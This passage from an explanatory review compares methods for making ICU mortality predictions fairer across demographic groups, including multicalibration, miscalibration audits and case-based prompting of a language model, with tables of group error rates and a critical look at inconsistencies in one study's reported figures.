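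Kumar and Rose then predicted hospital deaths among heart-failure patients, using MIMIC-IV and Stanford records. The effects on fairness depended on the type of model and on how similar the new patients were to those in the training data. A benefit found in the Boston data (MIMIC-IV) may therefore not appear at other hospitals.

### Correcting calibration where it fails

Lett and colleagues used multicalibration to correct finished models. A team lists the groups it cares about, such as Black women or patients over 75, and sorts each group's patients into bands by predicted risk. The algorithm finds a band where the predicted and actual death rates differ by more than a set tolerance, and shifts those scores towards the actual rate. Because the groups overlap, correcting one can disturb another, so the algorithm repeats this until no such band remains. A weaker version, multiaccuracy, corrects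 only each group's average error.

The correction can make predictions more accurate. OASIS overpredicted deaths among Black patients on MIMIC-III by 4.4 percentage points. Lowering each Black patient's predicted risk by that amount would reduce the group's mean squared error by about 0.002 without changing how its patients rank against each other. It would not equalise error rates between groups. Fewer Black survivors would be flagged as high-risk, but so would fewer Black patients who died, and the gap between groups in either false alarms or missed deaths could widen.

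The best evidence for multicalibration on related data is still Lett and colleagues' emergency-admission experiment, which improved calibration with almost no change in AUROC. Deaths in MIMIC-III are much rarer than admissions were in that experiment. A risk band with three deaths gives a very poor estimate of the actual death rate, so the algorithm may correct an apparent error that is due to chance.

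A team also has to know which groups to list. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, search for groups in the records. They train a random forest to predict the outcome and treat two patients as similar if many of its trees sort them into the same final branch. A clustering algorithm then groups similar patients into "pockets". They use separate data to measure the average prediction error in each pocket and whether it differs within the pocket between, say, Black and White patients.

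This separates two problems that look identical in an ordinary audit. Suppose a score predicts 4% mortality for low-risk patients when 2% die, and is accurate for everyone else. If 70% of Black patients and 50% of White patients are low-risk, the score overpredicts mortality by an average of 1.4 percentage points for Black patients and 1.0 for White patients. Halving every low-risk patient's score would correct both errors without using ethnicity, whereas a correction by ethnicity would wrongly lower the scores of high-risk Black patients.

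The real APACHE IVa score may have a problem of this kind. Modenesi and colleagues found that it predicted more than twice the observed death rate in a low-risk pocket that contained half of the scored stays they audited. They detected no error in a moderate-risk pocket. They call the analysis exploratory, and it doesn't establish whether the low-risk pocket explains why the score overpredicts mortality more for Black patients.

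The audit requires at least 100 patients, ten expected deaths and ten expected survivors from each group it compares within a pocket. It reserves only 30% of the data for testing. In the default MIMIC-Extract cohort, the test set would include about 250 Asian patients, enough for two pockets at most.

Neher and Wolfson use a decision tree for a similar search. For each characteristic, the method sorts patients by its value and compares the running share of deaths with the running share of predicted risk. For example, if patients under 60 account for 20% of deaths but 30% of the total predicted risk, the model's predictions are too high for them relative to older patients. The tree splits where the difference is largest, as long as a difference that large would rarely occur by chance. In six models of death after a heart attack, the splits repeatedly involved age, sex, blood pressure and the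 severity of heart failure. The method has not yet been tested on intensive-care records, and like the audit by pockets, it finds errors but does not correct them.

### Showing a language model its past mistakes

In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, each patient's data from the first day of intensive care and prompted it for the risk of death. They changed neither the model nor its thresholds. They used data from 45,153 MIMIC-IV patients and kept 13,546 of them for testing.

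For case-based prompting, the team collected about 400 training patients whose outcomes the model had predicted wrongly. For each new patient, a search finds cases of similar age, sex and race, then selects the one with the most similar clinical measurements. The prompt includes that case, its true outcome and a label for the type of bias involved. About 30% of patients have no sufficiently similar case and get an ordinary prompt. The team also compared a third prompt, in which they gave no cases but told the model to avoid demographic bias and reason step by step.

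The false negative rates were as follows:

| Group | Basic prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Case-based prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30.6% | 24.2% | 25.9% |
| Women | 22.3% | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| White | 25.1% | 22.1% | 25.3% |
| Black | 19.3% | 17.5% | 24.8% |
| Asian | 24.3% | 21.7% | 22.2% |
| Other | 33.6% | 25.7% | 27.5% |

With the case-based prompt, the gap between men and women fell from 8.3 points to 0.3. Out of every 100 deaths in each group, the model caught about five more among men and missed about three more among women. The gap between White and Black patients fell from 5.8 points to 0.5 because the model missed more deaths among Black patients; White patients did not benefit. "Other" patients benefited, with a fall of 6.1 points.

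The step-by-step prompt missed fewer deaths than the case-based prompt in every group, although its gender gap was 3.5 points. On these figures, a hospital worried about missed deaths should prefer the step-by-step prompt if it can accept the extra false alarms.

These group rates conflict with the paper's main results. The main results give the case-based prompt a sensitivity of 85.0%, meaning it missed 15.0% of deaths overall, which is impossible if it missed about 26% of deaths among both men and women. They give the step-by-step prompt a sensitivity of 63.2%, but its group rates imply a sensitivity between 75.8% and 79.3%. The group rates may come from a different threshold, but it is unclear which results to believe.

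Zhang, Long and colleagues also report that case-based prompting improved the language model's AUROC from 0.806 to 0.873, slightly above the 0.866 of XGBoost, a conventional model built from decision trees. XGBoost's probabilities were still more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.100 for the language model. XGBoost's reported precision of 32.7% looks too low. At its stated sensitivity and specificity, and a death rate of 14.5%, precision should be about 45%, which would put its F1 above the language model's.

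In one worrying example from the paper, the case-based prompt led the model to lower a 57-year-old Asian man's predicted risk from 55% to 45%, partly because similar cases had shown overestimated risk in non-White patients. This correction was based on race and on very few cases, and at a 50% threshold it would have removed the man's high-risk flag.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it tries to equalise | Group needed for each new patient? | Who gained or lost |
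|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | Error rates | Yes | All eight groups lost accuracy in the MIMIC-III notes test |
| Minimax training | Nothing directly, but it lowers the highest group loss | No | More deaths caught, many more survivors flagged |
| Robust or balanced training | Losses, or each group's weight in training | No | No group did better than with ordinary training in intensive care |
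| Data from other hospitals | Nothing directly | No | Varied by group and hospital, with few patients in small groups |
| Reweighting or synthetic patients | Each group's weight in training, sometimes outcomes too | No | Smaller groups gained in some simulations, with mixed results on real data |
| Multicalibration | Predicted and actual death rates | Yes, if ethnicity or gender defines the groups | Better calibration in emergency data, with little loss in ranking |
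| Case-based prompting | Nothing directly | Yes, to find similar cases | Fewer deaths missed among men and "Other" patients, more among women and Black patients |

Needing a group label is a practical problem as well as an ethical one, because some patients have no recorded ethnicity. A hospital using separate thresholds would have to choose one for these patients without knowing their group. Multicalibration can treat "unknown" as a group and move these patients' scores towards their actual death rate.
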